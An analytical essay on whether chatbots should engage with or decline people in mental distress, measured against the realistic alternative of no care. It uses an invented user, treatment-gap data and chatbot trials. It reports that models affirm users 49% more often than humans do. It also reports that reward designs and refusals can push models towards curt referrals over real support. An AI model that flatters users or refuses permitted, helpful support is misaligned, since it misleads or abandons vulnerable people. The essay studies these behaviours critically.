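# Judging chatbot mental health harms against the realistic alternative of no care

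## The choice between engaging and declining, and what each is compared with

Companies that run general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have to decide in advance how the chatbots will reply to people in mental distress. Talking with a distressed person may help, make no difference, or make things worse, while declining to talk may push the person towards better help or leave them with none. Many of these people have no therapist, and the treatment gap, meaning the share of people with a mental disorder who receive no treatment for it, is large in most countries. This suggests comparing the chatbot with no care rather than with a good therapist. No care means no professional help. People without professional help may still have friends, use self-help, and recover, and many get over depression without treatment.

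Suppose that Joan, an invented example, is 41 and does the payroll for a bus company. Her doctor gave her the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks she had problems such as sleeping badly, feeling tired or feeling bad about herself. She scored 13 out of 27, which doctors call moderate; higher scores are worse. Her doctor referred her for talking therapy, and four months later she is still on the waiting list. She has a sister she rings on Sundays and a couple of friends she has been avoiding. At 1:20 on a Wednesday night, she opens the chatbot she uses for work emails. She writes that she can't sleep, that she keeps going over a mistake she made on Monday, and that she doubts anybody would notice if she stopped turning up. She mentions no plan to hurt herself. The last remark could mean that she is thinking about suicide, or only that she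 is sick of her job.

### What the chatbot can reply

The chatbot could engage fully, asking what happened on Monday, responding to the guilt, and carrying on for as long as Joan wanted. It could engage with limits. It would then have much the same conversation, but ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide, offer no diagnosis, decline to agree that nobody would notice, and suggest ringing her sister or a crisis line if the night gets worse. It could send a bare referral, telling her in a line or two to contact a professional without responding to what she wrote. Or it could refuse, telling her it can't discuss this.

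Engaging means replying to the substance of what a distressed user says, with or without limits and referrals. Declining means withholding the support the user asked for, whether by refusing outright or by giving only a referral. A crisis referral recommends contacting a crisis line, emergency service, clinician or trusted person, and it can appear in either kind of reply. Whether to refer a user and whether to talk to them are therefore separate questions, though people often argue as if a chatbot had to choose between referring and talking.

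The border between engaging and declining is blurry in practice. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support. Their paper, *Beyond the Single Turn*, counts a reply as a refusal if it fails to meet a request in the way the user expected in that context, so a gentle change of subject can count. One interviewee had learned to spot boilerplate buried in paragraphs that appeared to continue the conversation. She preferred blunt refusals because she could at least tell what they were.

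*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides replies to risky requests more finely, into direct refusal, refusal with a reason, redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without the actionable part) and full compliance. When 480 people rated such replies, partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with direct refusal, but the nine models examined rarely produced it. The requests concerned things like offensive jokes and privacy, not distress, and the ratings don't show whether a reply helped the person who received it.

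A chatbot that turns Joan away does so largely because of how its developer trained it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two generations of this training at OpenAI. Under the older method, the model learned to treat each prompt as either safe or unsafe, and to answer fully or refuse. Wording then matters a great deal: the company's o3 model answered one version of a technical question in full and flatly refused a reworded version that asked for the same information. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to grading the reply instead of the request. The model learned to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general and permissible help, and a refusal that comes with a reason and some alternatives. One automatic grader scores the reply's helpfulness, *h*, from 0 to 1. Another scores its safety, *s*, from 0 to 1.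 The reward is the product:

reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a warm and detailed answer to Joan scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.5 for safety, because parts of it are borderline under the policy. A polite referral scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Multiplied together, the scores give the answer a reward of 0.45 and the referral 0.50, so training nudges the model towards the referral. OpenAI's published tests covered crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, so applying the scheme to Joan is an extrapolation. Both graders receive only the prompt and the final response, so the reward doesn't account for what Joan does after reading it.

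### What would have happened otherwise

Whether the reply was good depends on what Joan does next. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same user if the chatbot had acted differently. Nobody observes it, because Joan gets only one reply. Researchers work around this by comparing groups of people. The comparator is the condition that a trial or judgement measures the chatbot against.

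The baseline is the state of affairs against which an outcome counts as a harm or a benefit. Suppose Joan's PHQ-9 score falls from 13 to 12 in the month after she starts talking to the chatbot, but would have fallen to 11 without it. She is one point better off if the baseline is her starting score, but the chatbot has left her one point worse off if the baseline is the counterfactual.

The basic formula for the choice is short:

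effect of engaging = expected outcome if the chatbot engages − expected outcome if it declines

Most of the difficulty sits in the expected outcome after declining, because people do something after a chatbot declines. Joan might lie awake, ring her sister, call a helpline, reword the message until the chatbot answers, or open a different chatbot. So that quantity is itself an average:

expected outcome if it declines = *p*₁*y*₁ + *p*₂*y*₂ + *p*₃*y*₃ + …

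Each *p* is the share of users who take a particular course after the chatbot declines, and each *y* is those users' average outcome.

Whether engaging or declining is better can depend on how many users find help after the chatbot declines, even if the outcome of engaging stays the same. As a toy example, suppose that users like Joan score 12.5 on the PHQ-9 a month later if the chatbot engages. If it declines, a share *q* of them reach a person who helps and score 9, while the rest reach nobody and score 14. The expected score after declining is then 14 − 5*q*. If one user in ten reaches help, the expected score is 13.5, and engaging is a point better. If half of them do, it is 11.5, and declining is a point better. The two are equal when *q* is 30%. That figure is a break-even rate, meaning the rate of serious harm, or of successful referral, at which engaging and declining have equal expected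 outcomes.

Averages like this can hide rare harms. If engaging led one user in 50,000 to suicide, the mean PHQ-9 depression score would not visibly change, so deaths and other serious harms need a separate count.

The formula also assumes that Joan has already written her message, but a company's policy for millions of people affects who writes in the first place. Once people learn that a chatbot will listen at one in the morning, some will write to it instead of ringing a sister. This is displacement, the use of a chatbot in place of human help the user would otherwise have sought. It can make a policy of engaging worse than its individual conversations suggest, since each might look fine given that the person had already written.

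### How the answer changes with the comparator

*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) argues that people who interpret research on chatbots keep overlooking what chatbot use is compared with. Tappin says the effect of using a chatbot depends on the alternative, which can change both the size of the effect and whether it is harmful or beneficial. He compares this with drug testing, where the same drug may look good against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. He acknowledges that the point is elementary in the study of cause and effect, but thinks it bears repeating because headlines and policies ignore it.

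Experiments on loneliness usually report an effect size (*d* or *g*), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. When a study measures symptoms, a negative effect size means fewer symptoms. If PHQ-9 scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect size of −0.4 means that the treated group's average ended up 2 points lower than the other group's. Some papers also use *d* for the change within a single group.

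De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways and measured their loneliness just before and after. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 instructed to be a talkative companion called Jessie. The last column below subtracts each alternative's change in loneliness from the chatbot's, so a negative number favours the chatbot.

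| 15 minutes spent | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change | Chatbot's change minus this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | |
| Texting a stranger | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | +0.35 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | −3.69 |
| Doing nothing | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | −11.67 |

Chatbot users' loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The benefit looks much larger when they are compared with people who did nothing, partly because those people got lonelier, but it disappears when they are compared with people who interacted with a stranger.

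These numbers are shaky. The researchers recruited 601 people and dropped 305 for failing comprehension checks, most of them over one confusing question asked after the 15 minutes. Tappin points out that dropping people based on questions asked after the treatment can bias the result, although De Freitas and colleagues report that the findings hold when they ignore that question. The remaining groups had between 37 and 58 people each and started from rather different levels of loneliness. The fall in the YouTube group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. "Doing nothing" meant having no device, no other person and no pet. Hardly anyone spends a lonely evening that way, so this comparison probably overstates the chatbot's benefit.

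A second experiment ran for a week, with a GPT-4 chatbot that could remember earlier conversations. The comparison group only answered the loneliness questions each day, which took under two minutes. This is close to an assessment-only control in a treatment trial, where a group fills in questionnaires and receives no treatment. Chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before each daily chat and 30.7 after it, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely after chatting than the comparison group. But they began each new session about as lonely as the comparison group, which averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, describes the reductions as momentary.

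Trials that measured outcomes later have found less benefit from chatbots. In Li, Folk and colleagues' *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), first-year university students spent two weeks texting daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a brief daily journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily conversations with the companion app Replika to daily word games. It found no overall effect on loneliness among 183 participants after 21 days, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

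The two lines of research seem to conflict only on journaling. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's account of a seminar on De Freitas's work, reports that the chatbot beat journaling, while Li's chatbot only tied with it. The timing of the measurements probably explains much of the difference. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* notes that Li's students also reported a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but two weeks later they were no less lonely than those who had journaled. In the same account, the senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, cautions that students have many chances to meet people and that chatbots might do more for the isolated. Joan is somewhere in between, because she has people to ring but won't ring them at twenty past one.

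These experiments are good evidence that the comparator matters, but weak evidence about Joan's case. None of them included a chatbot that declined. Participants who did nothing or watched videos did so because a researcher asked them to, whereas Joan would be alone with her thoughts just after being refused help. That could easily be worse, or it could finally make her ring somebody. The experiments also studied loneliness, not depression, and used chatbots well behind current ones.

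### The sycophancy study

Tappin's main example is a study that found harm from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models on requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and descriptions of harmful acts. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

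The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic model, which affirmed users about as often as commercial products do, and the rest got a model that disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right (1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.26). They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (−0.49, from −0.75 to −0.22). They rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again, which gives developers a reason to keep their models sycophantic.

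Tappin accepts these results but disputes the conclusions people draw from them. The experiments compare a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one. In one experiment, the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people get that response from the friend or spouse they would normally complain to, who might well be more sycophantic than the chatbot. The human responses behind the 49% figure came mostly from strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, not from people who knew the user.

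Cheng and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They explain that they had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also checked the Reddit verdicts against those of other online raters, which helps with the worry that Reddit is unusual but not that the raters are strangers. They write that uncritical affirmation may leave users "worse off than if they had not sought advice at all". That may be true, but their design can't show it because nobody in the experiments went without advice.

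The criticism has limits. Tappin holds that the right comparator depends on the aim, and that for learning how chatbots affect people and society, it is whatever people would have been doing otherwise. A developer often has the narrower aim of deciding which of two versions of a model to release, and comparing a more sycophantic version with a less sycophantic one is the right kind of experiment for that decision. Tappin also concedes that it is hard to find out what people would have been doing otherwise. Records of online activity miss what people do offline, and surveys depend on memory and stated intentions. The alternatives also shift as chatbots spread, since the friend Joan might have called could be talking to a chatbot too.

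### Worse than a therapist, worse than nothing, or worse than a better chatbot

Much of the public argument about chatbots and mental health mixes up three comparisons.

Whether a chatbot is worse than a therapist matters to a health service considering replacing therapists, and to anyone who could see a therapist but might not bother. It has little bearing on what help Joan should get tonight, because no therapist is available to her. It would matter in her case if the chatbot made her feel well enough to leave the waiting list.

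The question of whether a chatbot is worse than nothing is closer to the choice between engaging and declining. Trials often address it by using a waitlist control, a group told that they will receive the treatment later. Tappin discusses a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health treatment, in which people with clinical-level symptoms improved more over four weeks than a waitlist group did. Critics objected that waiting can make people worse, which would inflate the chatbot's apparent benefit. The university's press release leaned towards claiming that Therabot rivalled human therapy, although no group in the trial saw a human therapist. A waitlist is a more realistic comparison for Joan than for most people because she is on one.

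What happens after a chatbot declines can depend on the user, so "nothing" is the wrong word for it. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed has a disability and saves her limited energy for the people she can see. She told them that losing ChatGPT would not give her a full social calendar: "It would just mean I was more alone and more ..." Someone else in her place might have called someone.

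Developers have the most control over how a chatbot compares with a better chatbot. The sycophancy study is relevant to this comparison, as is one of De Freitas's experiments. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that in this experiment an ordinary AI assistant reduced loneliness only slightly, while a version instructed to be friendly and caring reduced it more. A chatbot can be better than nothing but worse than a therapist and worse than it could easily have been, so a company that has shown only that its product beats no care has not shown that it took reasonable care in building it.

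If the only chatbot that would engage with Joan would also agree with her that nobody would notice, declining may well be safer. But if the developer could build one that asks her about suicide and helps her get through to the morning, declining should be compared with that chatbot's reply. Engaging should likewise be compared with a referral that names her local crisis line and tells her what will happen when she calls, because a curt refusal is much easier to improve on.

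## Finding out what help users would otherwise have

Joan has a sister, a doctor who knows her score and a place on a waiting list. Of the other people who write to a chatbot at night, some see a therapist every week and some have nobody. The expected outcome of declining to help is an average over all these users, so a company needs to know roughly how many have each kind of help and would turn to it. People who argue about chatbots tend to cite the treatment gap instead of estimating this.

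### How large the treatment gap is

*Service coverage for major depressive disorder* (Santomauro, Vos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 9.1% of people with major depression worldwide received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. That meant either a month of medication and four visits to a doctor, or eight psychotherapy visits with any professional. The share was 27% in high-income countries and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. These are close to official figures, since one of the researchers works at the World Health Organization and work is under way to build the estimates into its monitoring. But the team had survey data from only 31 countries and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

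In the United States, 137 million people lived in areas that the federal government classed as short of mental health professionals in December 2025, according to Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026). This often-cited count is about 40% of the population, but it covers everyone in those areas, including people who are well and people who already have a therapist. In England, about half of people with common mental health problems receive treatment, mostly medication rather than therapy, according to a national survey cited in Gilbert's *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*.

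Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, write that 23% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment in high-income countries and 8% in poorer ones, but the second figure is wrong. Their source, *The global gap in treatment coverage for major depressive disorder* (Moitra, Santomauro and colleagues, 2022), pooled 149 studies and found that in poorer countries 8% used any mental health service and 3% got minimally adequate treatment.

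| Share of people with depression who, within a year | High-income countries | Low- and lower-middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Used any health service for it | 51% (20–82) | 20% (1–53) |
| Used a mental health service | 33% (8–66) | 8% (under 1–36) |
| Received minimally adequate treatment | 23% (2–55) | 3% (under 1–25) |

The intervals are too wide for the exact numbers to be reliable. The differences between the rows matter more. If Joan has depression and has seen her doctor about it, she counts in the top row even though she has had no treatment. If she eventually gets six sessions of therapy and feels fine, she still won't count in the bottom row. In São Paulo, a third of people with depression had been seen in health services but only 8.5% had received effective treatment, according to *Towards measuring effective coverage*. So the treatment gap there is either 67% or 91.5%,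 depending on what counts as treatment, and many people in the larger gap have a doctor they could go back to.

### Why people go without care

It is tempting to picture everyone in the gap as wanting a therapist and failing to get one. WHO surveys of households in 21 countries suggest otherwise. *Care pathways for people with major depressive disorder* breaks their results down in a way that allows a rough count. Of every 100 people with depression:

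- 43 saw no need for treatment
- 17 saw a need but didn't visit anybody about it
- 23 or so visited somebody but received less than minimally adequate care
- 16 or 17 received minimally adequate care

We can't tell from the surveys why the 43 saw no need. Some may have had mild symptoms, and stigma may have put others off. The 17 don't all lack interest in care, because they would include anyone who tried and failed to get an appointment. A chatbot that declines to talk to people who see no need for treatment probably won't lead many of them to see a therapist. It also may not harm them much if they were right that they didn't need one.

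People who want care often have to wait for it. Kuta and colleagues cite average waits of more than three months. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a US average of 48 days and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were taking no new patients. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a figure of about 1.8 million people on National Health Service (NHS) waiting lists for mental health care in the United Kingdom. Other people go without care because they are too busy, can't pay, or would rather handle things themselves.

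Vecchione and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Data & Society, followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate an online service offered. Several had friends but held back from confiding in them because they didn't want to be the one who always has problems. Joan is in the same situation with the friends she has been avoiding, so a survey that recorded only whether she has friends would badly overstate her chance of calling one.

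### Who uses chatbots for support, and what other help they have

The treatment gap describes people with a disorder, and many chatbot users don't have one. Chatbot users are also self-selected, and people who look for help tend to look in several places, so chatbot users could easily have more professional help than other people.

Many people now use chatbots for mental health support, though estimates vary with the question asked and the people surveyed. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites estimates of roughly 24% of adults in the United States, 28% of surveyed community members in Australia and 37% of adults in the United Kingdom. It also cites a survey of consumers in ten countries or regions, about 54% of whom had used AI tools for their emotional or mental well-being.

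The best evidence on what other help users have comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 about both AI use and professional care. Here "AI users" means people who discuss or manage their mental health with AI in a typical week. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

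| Contact with a mental health professional | AI users (638) | Everyone else (1,167) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing one now | 27% | 19% |
| Saw one in the past only | 53% | 45% |
| Never saw one | 20% | 35% |

These AI users had more experience of professional care than the other respondents and were no more likely to lack a close friend to confide in. The figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, since the respondents came from a commercial online panel and had agreed to a survey about seeking help. Recruitment is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups, because the invitation didn't mention AI.

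Other surveys roughly agree with this. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that the share was 27.7% among those who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months. This implies that about 30% of the young users had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, compared with 21% of all respondents. In Belgium, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) found that 57.5% of the student users surveyed were or had been in psychological treatment. Those were psychology students, who may be unusually willing to try treatment, but most of the users whom the same researchers recruited from the general public were also receiving or had received professional help.

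So most users in these samples have no therapist, but it seems wrong to say that most American adults who use chatbots have never had access to one. About half of the AI users in the survey by Ueda and colleagues had seen a professional and stopped. They might have stopped because they recovered, ran out of money or disliked it, and what they would do if a chatbot turned them away depends heavily on the reason.

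People in severe distress need separate attention. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a survey published in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, and among those in severe psychological distress, almost half had. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for support. But their odds of using it heavily, meaning daily or for long stretches on several days a week, were about 2.4 times as high.

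The other group is people whose helpers don't know they use a chatbot. Of the young Americans who had asked one for advice, 63% had told nobody. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu, who led that survey, said parents and physicians should ask about chatbot use because they might discover a problem. Among the Belgian students with experience of treatment, 83% hadn't told their therapist. A therapist who doesn't know about the conversations can't correct bad advice from the chatbot.

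People who have a therapist also can't always reach them when they need help. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues followed used the chatbot to fill gaps in their support: times when their therapist was unavailable, worries too small to bring to a friend, and things they were ashamed to say aloud. Someone with a therapy appointment on Thursday may have no more help at twenty past one in the morning than Joan does.

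### Whether chatbots displace other help

If many users have other help, a company should worry about its chatbot replacing that help as well as about leaving people with no help. Ueda and colleagues asked the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional whether they now went more or less often than before they started using AI for support.

| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Go less | Same | Go more |
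|---|---|---|---|
| All (511) | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| In treatment now (172) | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| In treatment only in the past (339) | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 51% | 37% | 12% |

The 28% doesn't measure the rate of displacement. People also see professionals less because they finish therapy, lose insurance or get better, whether or not they have a chatbot. Some may start using a chatbot heavily because their therapy ended. The survey has no comparison group to show how often visits fall among similar people who don't use AI, and it relies on people's memory of their own habits.

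The question could also miss cases where a chatbot replaced other help. It went only to people who had seen a professional at some point, so it leaves out anyone who never made a first appointment because they felt well enough after talking to a chatbot. It also didn't cover whether people rang their friends or family less, so Joan's Sunday calls to her sister could stop without changing any number in the table.

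A cross-sectional survey, which questions people once, can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. Suppose there are 100 distressed people and 100 others, and that without chatbots 40% of the distressed and 5% of the others would see a therapist. Sixty of the distressed and ten of the others start using a chatbot, which makes each of them a quarter less likely to see a therapist. A survey would then show that 26% of chatbot users see a therapist, compared with 16% of non-users. Because distress makes people more likely to use both, chatbots would appear to increase the use of therapy when they had reduced it. The finding that AI users have more contact with professionals is therefore good evidence about what help they have, but almost none about whether chatbots replace that help.

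The effect of chatbot use on whether people seek other help may differ between groups. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) found that students treated generative AI as a complement to therapy, while a national sample of adults approached it as a substitute. Researchers could test the effect directly by offering a chatbot to a random half of a large group, or encouraging that half to use one, and counting everyone's contact with friends and professionals over the following months.

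### No care does not mean no change

Many people recover from depression untreated, so we can't assume that a user who would have had no professional help would have stayed depressed. Whiteford and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating remission from untreated major depression*, pooled waiting-list groups from trials with follow-up studies of untreated people. They estimated that 23% of untreated cases remit within three months, 32% within six months and 53% within a year. Remission here means the person no longer meets the criteria for depression.

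A more recent review of psychotherapy trials, *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change, and deterioration* (Cuijpers et al., 2021), gives a less hopeful picture of the first couple of months. After about two months, symptoms had at least halved in 16% of people on waiting lists, compared with 41% of those in therapy. The estimates use different definitions and periods, so they don't contradict each other. People who volunteer for a trial may also be harder cases than people who never seek treatment.

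Whiteford and colleagues estimate that a third of people with depression recover within six months without treatment, so a company could report that recovery rate among its depressed users even if its chatbot had no effect. People also tend to seek support when they feel at their worst, and would often have felt somewhat better a few weeks later without it. For both reasons, testimonials and before-and-after scores make chatbots look more helpful than they are.

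Going without care can still be harmful, though, even if many people recover untreated. By the same estimate, nearly half of untreated people are still depressed after a year, and some of those who recover will relapse. The estimate is also an average that includes both people who would have got over a bad month and people who have been ill for a decade. Some of the untreated people presumably recovered partly because their friends supported them. If a chatbot replaces those friends, it could lower the recovery rate that its developer is counting on.

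### Estimating the mix of alternatives for one product

None of these surveys measures what a particular company's own users would do. A company can estimate that, but it will need several methods because each has a different weakness.

The company should first decide whose alternatives it is counting. A rule about replies applies to every conversation, and heavy users have far more conversations than everyone else. The company therefore needs a random sample of users, to learn about the typical user, and a random sample of distressed conversations, to learn about the cases the rule mostly affects.

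The simplest approach is to survey people shortly after a conversation and ask what they would have done if the chatbot had been unavailable. The options should include a different chatbot, a specific kind of person (such as a friend), a helpline, a professional, and nothing. People are bad at predicting this, and they may say they would have called a friend because it makes them look good. It also helps to ask whether they had tried anyone else that day before opening the chatbot, and what they did the last time they felt this way and had no chatbot available.

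Questions about suicidal thoughts should be separate, since somebody might tell a friend about an argument at work but tell nobody that they want to die. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) provide a model in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*. They asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help, once for suicidal thoughts and once for general emotional problems, using a standard questionnaire with chatbots and anonymous online sources added. The questionnaire measures intentions, so a company would still have to check the answers against what people actually do.

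A company can ask users whom its chatbot has turned away what they did instead. With their consent, it could contact them a day later and again after a week to ask whom they spoke to and how they are. If it is already choosing between two acceptable replies, it can assign the replies at random and compare what users report, which would also help measure whether people follow crisis referrals. Many users won't respond, and those who are angry or in danger may be among the least likely to. The company should record non-respondents' outcomes as unknown instead of assuming they found help.

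Outages and withdrawals affect every user of a service, including people who would never answer a hypothetical question honestly. The best example so far is Ash, a wellbeing chatbot that its developer, Slingshot AI, withdrew from the United Kingdom in January 2026. Stamatis and colleagues asked former users where they had turned for support since then, and which source they had relied on most.

| Main source of support since Ash closed | Share of 384 respondents |
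|---|---|
| General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT | 27% |
| No support sought | 26% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16% |
| Private therapist or counsellor | 8% |
| Other wellbeing apps | 5% |
| NHS services | 5% |
| Everything else (books, groups, forums and so on) | 11% |

Most of these people had "no care" in the sense of no professional help, but only about a quarter had sought no support at all. Slightly more had moved to another chatbot. If a company adopts a strict policy of declining, some of the users it turns away will be talking to a competitor's chatbot within minutes, which may be better or worse.

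Slingshot AI ran this survey and has an obvious interest in showing that people suffered without Ash. Only 5.3% of invited users responded, and they had used Ash for a median of ten sessions, compared with two for the rest. Without assumptions about the non-respondents, the share of all invited users who turned mainly to professionals could be anywhere from under 1% to over 95%. The true figure is surely nearer the bottom of that range, but paying a small random sample of non-respondents to answer would narrow the range a lot. The question also didn't separate new help from old, so someone who named a therapist may have been seeing that therapist all along.

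A short outage is closer to Joan's situation than a permanent withdrawal, because it cuts people off during a bad night. A company could ask affected users the next morning what they did. It could also work with helplines to see whether contacts rose during the outage in the affected regions but not elsewhere.

The company should then break the results down by country, age and severity. Santomauro and colleagues estimate that more than 30% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment in Australia and Germany, but fewer than 5% do in 90 other countries, and that coverage rises from age 15 to about 40. Results from Sydney would therefore be badly wrong for Lagos, and results from adults may be wrong for teenagers. The company should also break the results down by intensity of use, because heavy users in the survey by Ueda and colleagues were twice as likely as lighter users to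 say they now saw professionals less. People with moderate to severe symptoms were about as likely as others to say this (26% and 30%).

An average can hide differences between users that should change the decision. In the toy example of users like Joan, engaging and declining were equally good when 30% of those turned away reached a person who helped. Suppose half of users live with a partner and half live alone, and that 40% of the first group but only 10% of the second would reach such a person. The average is 25%, so a single rule for everyone would favour engaging, although declining would be better for those who live with a partner. A chatbot usually can't tell from the first message which group a user belongs to, but it can ask whether there is anyone they could talk to tonight.

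## Estimating how much chatbots help

If Joan answers that there is nobody she could ring tonight, the case for engaging with her rests mostly on how much the conversation would help. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people to a chatbot or a comparison group by chance and measure everyone's symptoms some weeks later. People in the comparison group get nothing, join a waiting list or do something else, and the measured benefit of the chatbot differs greatly depending on which. These trials don't test a chatbot that engages against one that declines.

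### Chatbots compared with no intervention

Kuta and colleagues ran the trial closest to Joan's situation, because one of their groups used ordinary ChatGPT and they admitted only people who weren't receiving psychiatric treatment. In the winter of 2024–25 they compared three groups, 147 English-speaking adults in all, for three weeks:

- 44 people used ChatMind, a therapy chatbot that asks about a problem and then steers the user towards a solution or a small first step. Their instructions were to have three sessions a week, each of roughly 10 or 30 minutes.
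- 60 people talked to ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4o model, about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes.
- 43 people formed an assessment-only control group. The researchers asked them not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

The table gives each chatbot's effect size relative to the control group, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the chatbot group did better, except on well-being, where a positive number does.

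| Outcome after three weeks | Therapy chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) |
| Depression severity and impairment | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) |
| Anxiety | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) |
| Well-being | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) |

Only the PHQ-9 results are statistically significant. The benefit was 2.7 points for the therapy chatbot and 2.5 for ChatGPT, both less than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues take as the smallest clinically important difference. About a quarter of each benefit comes from a 0.6-point rise in the control group's scores, which may be due to chance. If the ChatGPT result applied to Joan, she would score about 10.5 in three weeks instead of 13. She would probably notice some difference but would still have moderate depression.

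The evidence for even this effect is fairly weak. A second depression questionnaire, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life, showed no clear benefit. The therapy chatbot's PHQ-9 result remained statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes, with a corrected P value of 0.046 against the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers used a one-tailed test, which tests only for improvement. A two-tailed test would have roughly doubled the P value, putting it above the threshold. The ChatGPT result came from an exploratory analysis with no correction.

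Many participants also dropped out, and the paper's figures for how many are inconsistent. In its table of participants, 66% of the therapy chatbot group dropped out, compared with 47% of the ChatGPT group and 44% of the control group. In its text, 36%, 40% and 35% of those groups did not complete the final survey. The researchers' statistical test for uneven dropout matches the table's figures, not the text's. Either way, more than a third of the final scores are missing. The analysis kept everyone in their original group and used a statistical model to handle the missing scores, which is reliable if the people who left were doing about as well as similar people who stayed. If those who found the chatbot useless were the most likely to leave, the true benefit is smaller than the reported one.

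Everyone also knew which group they were in. Most participants liked the idea of AI therapy before they began, and those who liked it most were more likely to stay to the end. When the alternative is no care, improvement from a placebo effect still counts as a benefit. If Joan feels better partly because she expects the chatbot to help, she has gained something a refusal wouldn't have given her. But some participants may have reported improvement they didn't feel, because they had spent three weeks on something and wanted to say it had worked. Those reports should be discounted, but the trial can't separate them from reports of real improvement.

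Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT, but the interval for the PHQ-9 comparison runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so either could be better than the other by about as much as both appeared to help compared with nothing. The result does make it hard to argue that only a purpose-built therapy chatbot can help, which matters because Joan, like many people, opened the chatbot she already had. In the ChatGPT group, 62% completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, who needed a promotional code to use it.

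### Chatbots compared with a waiting list

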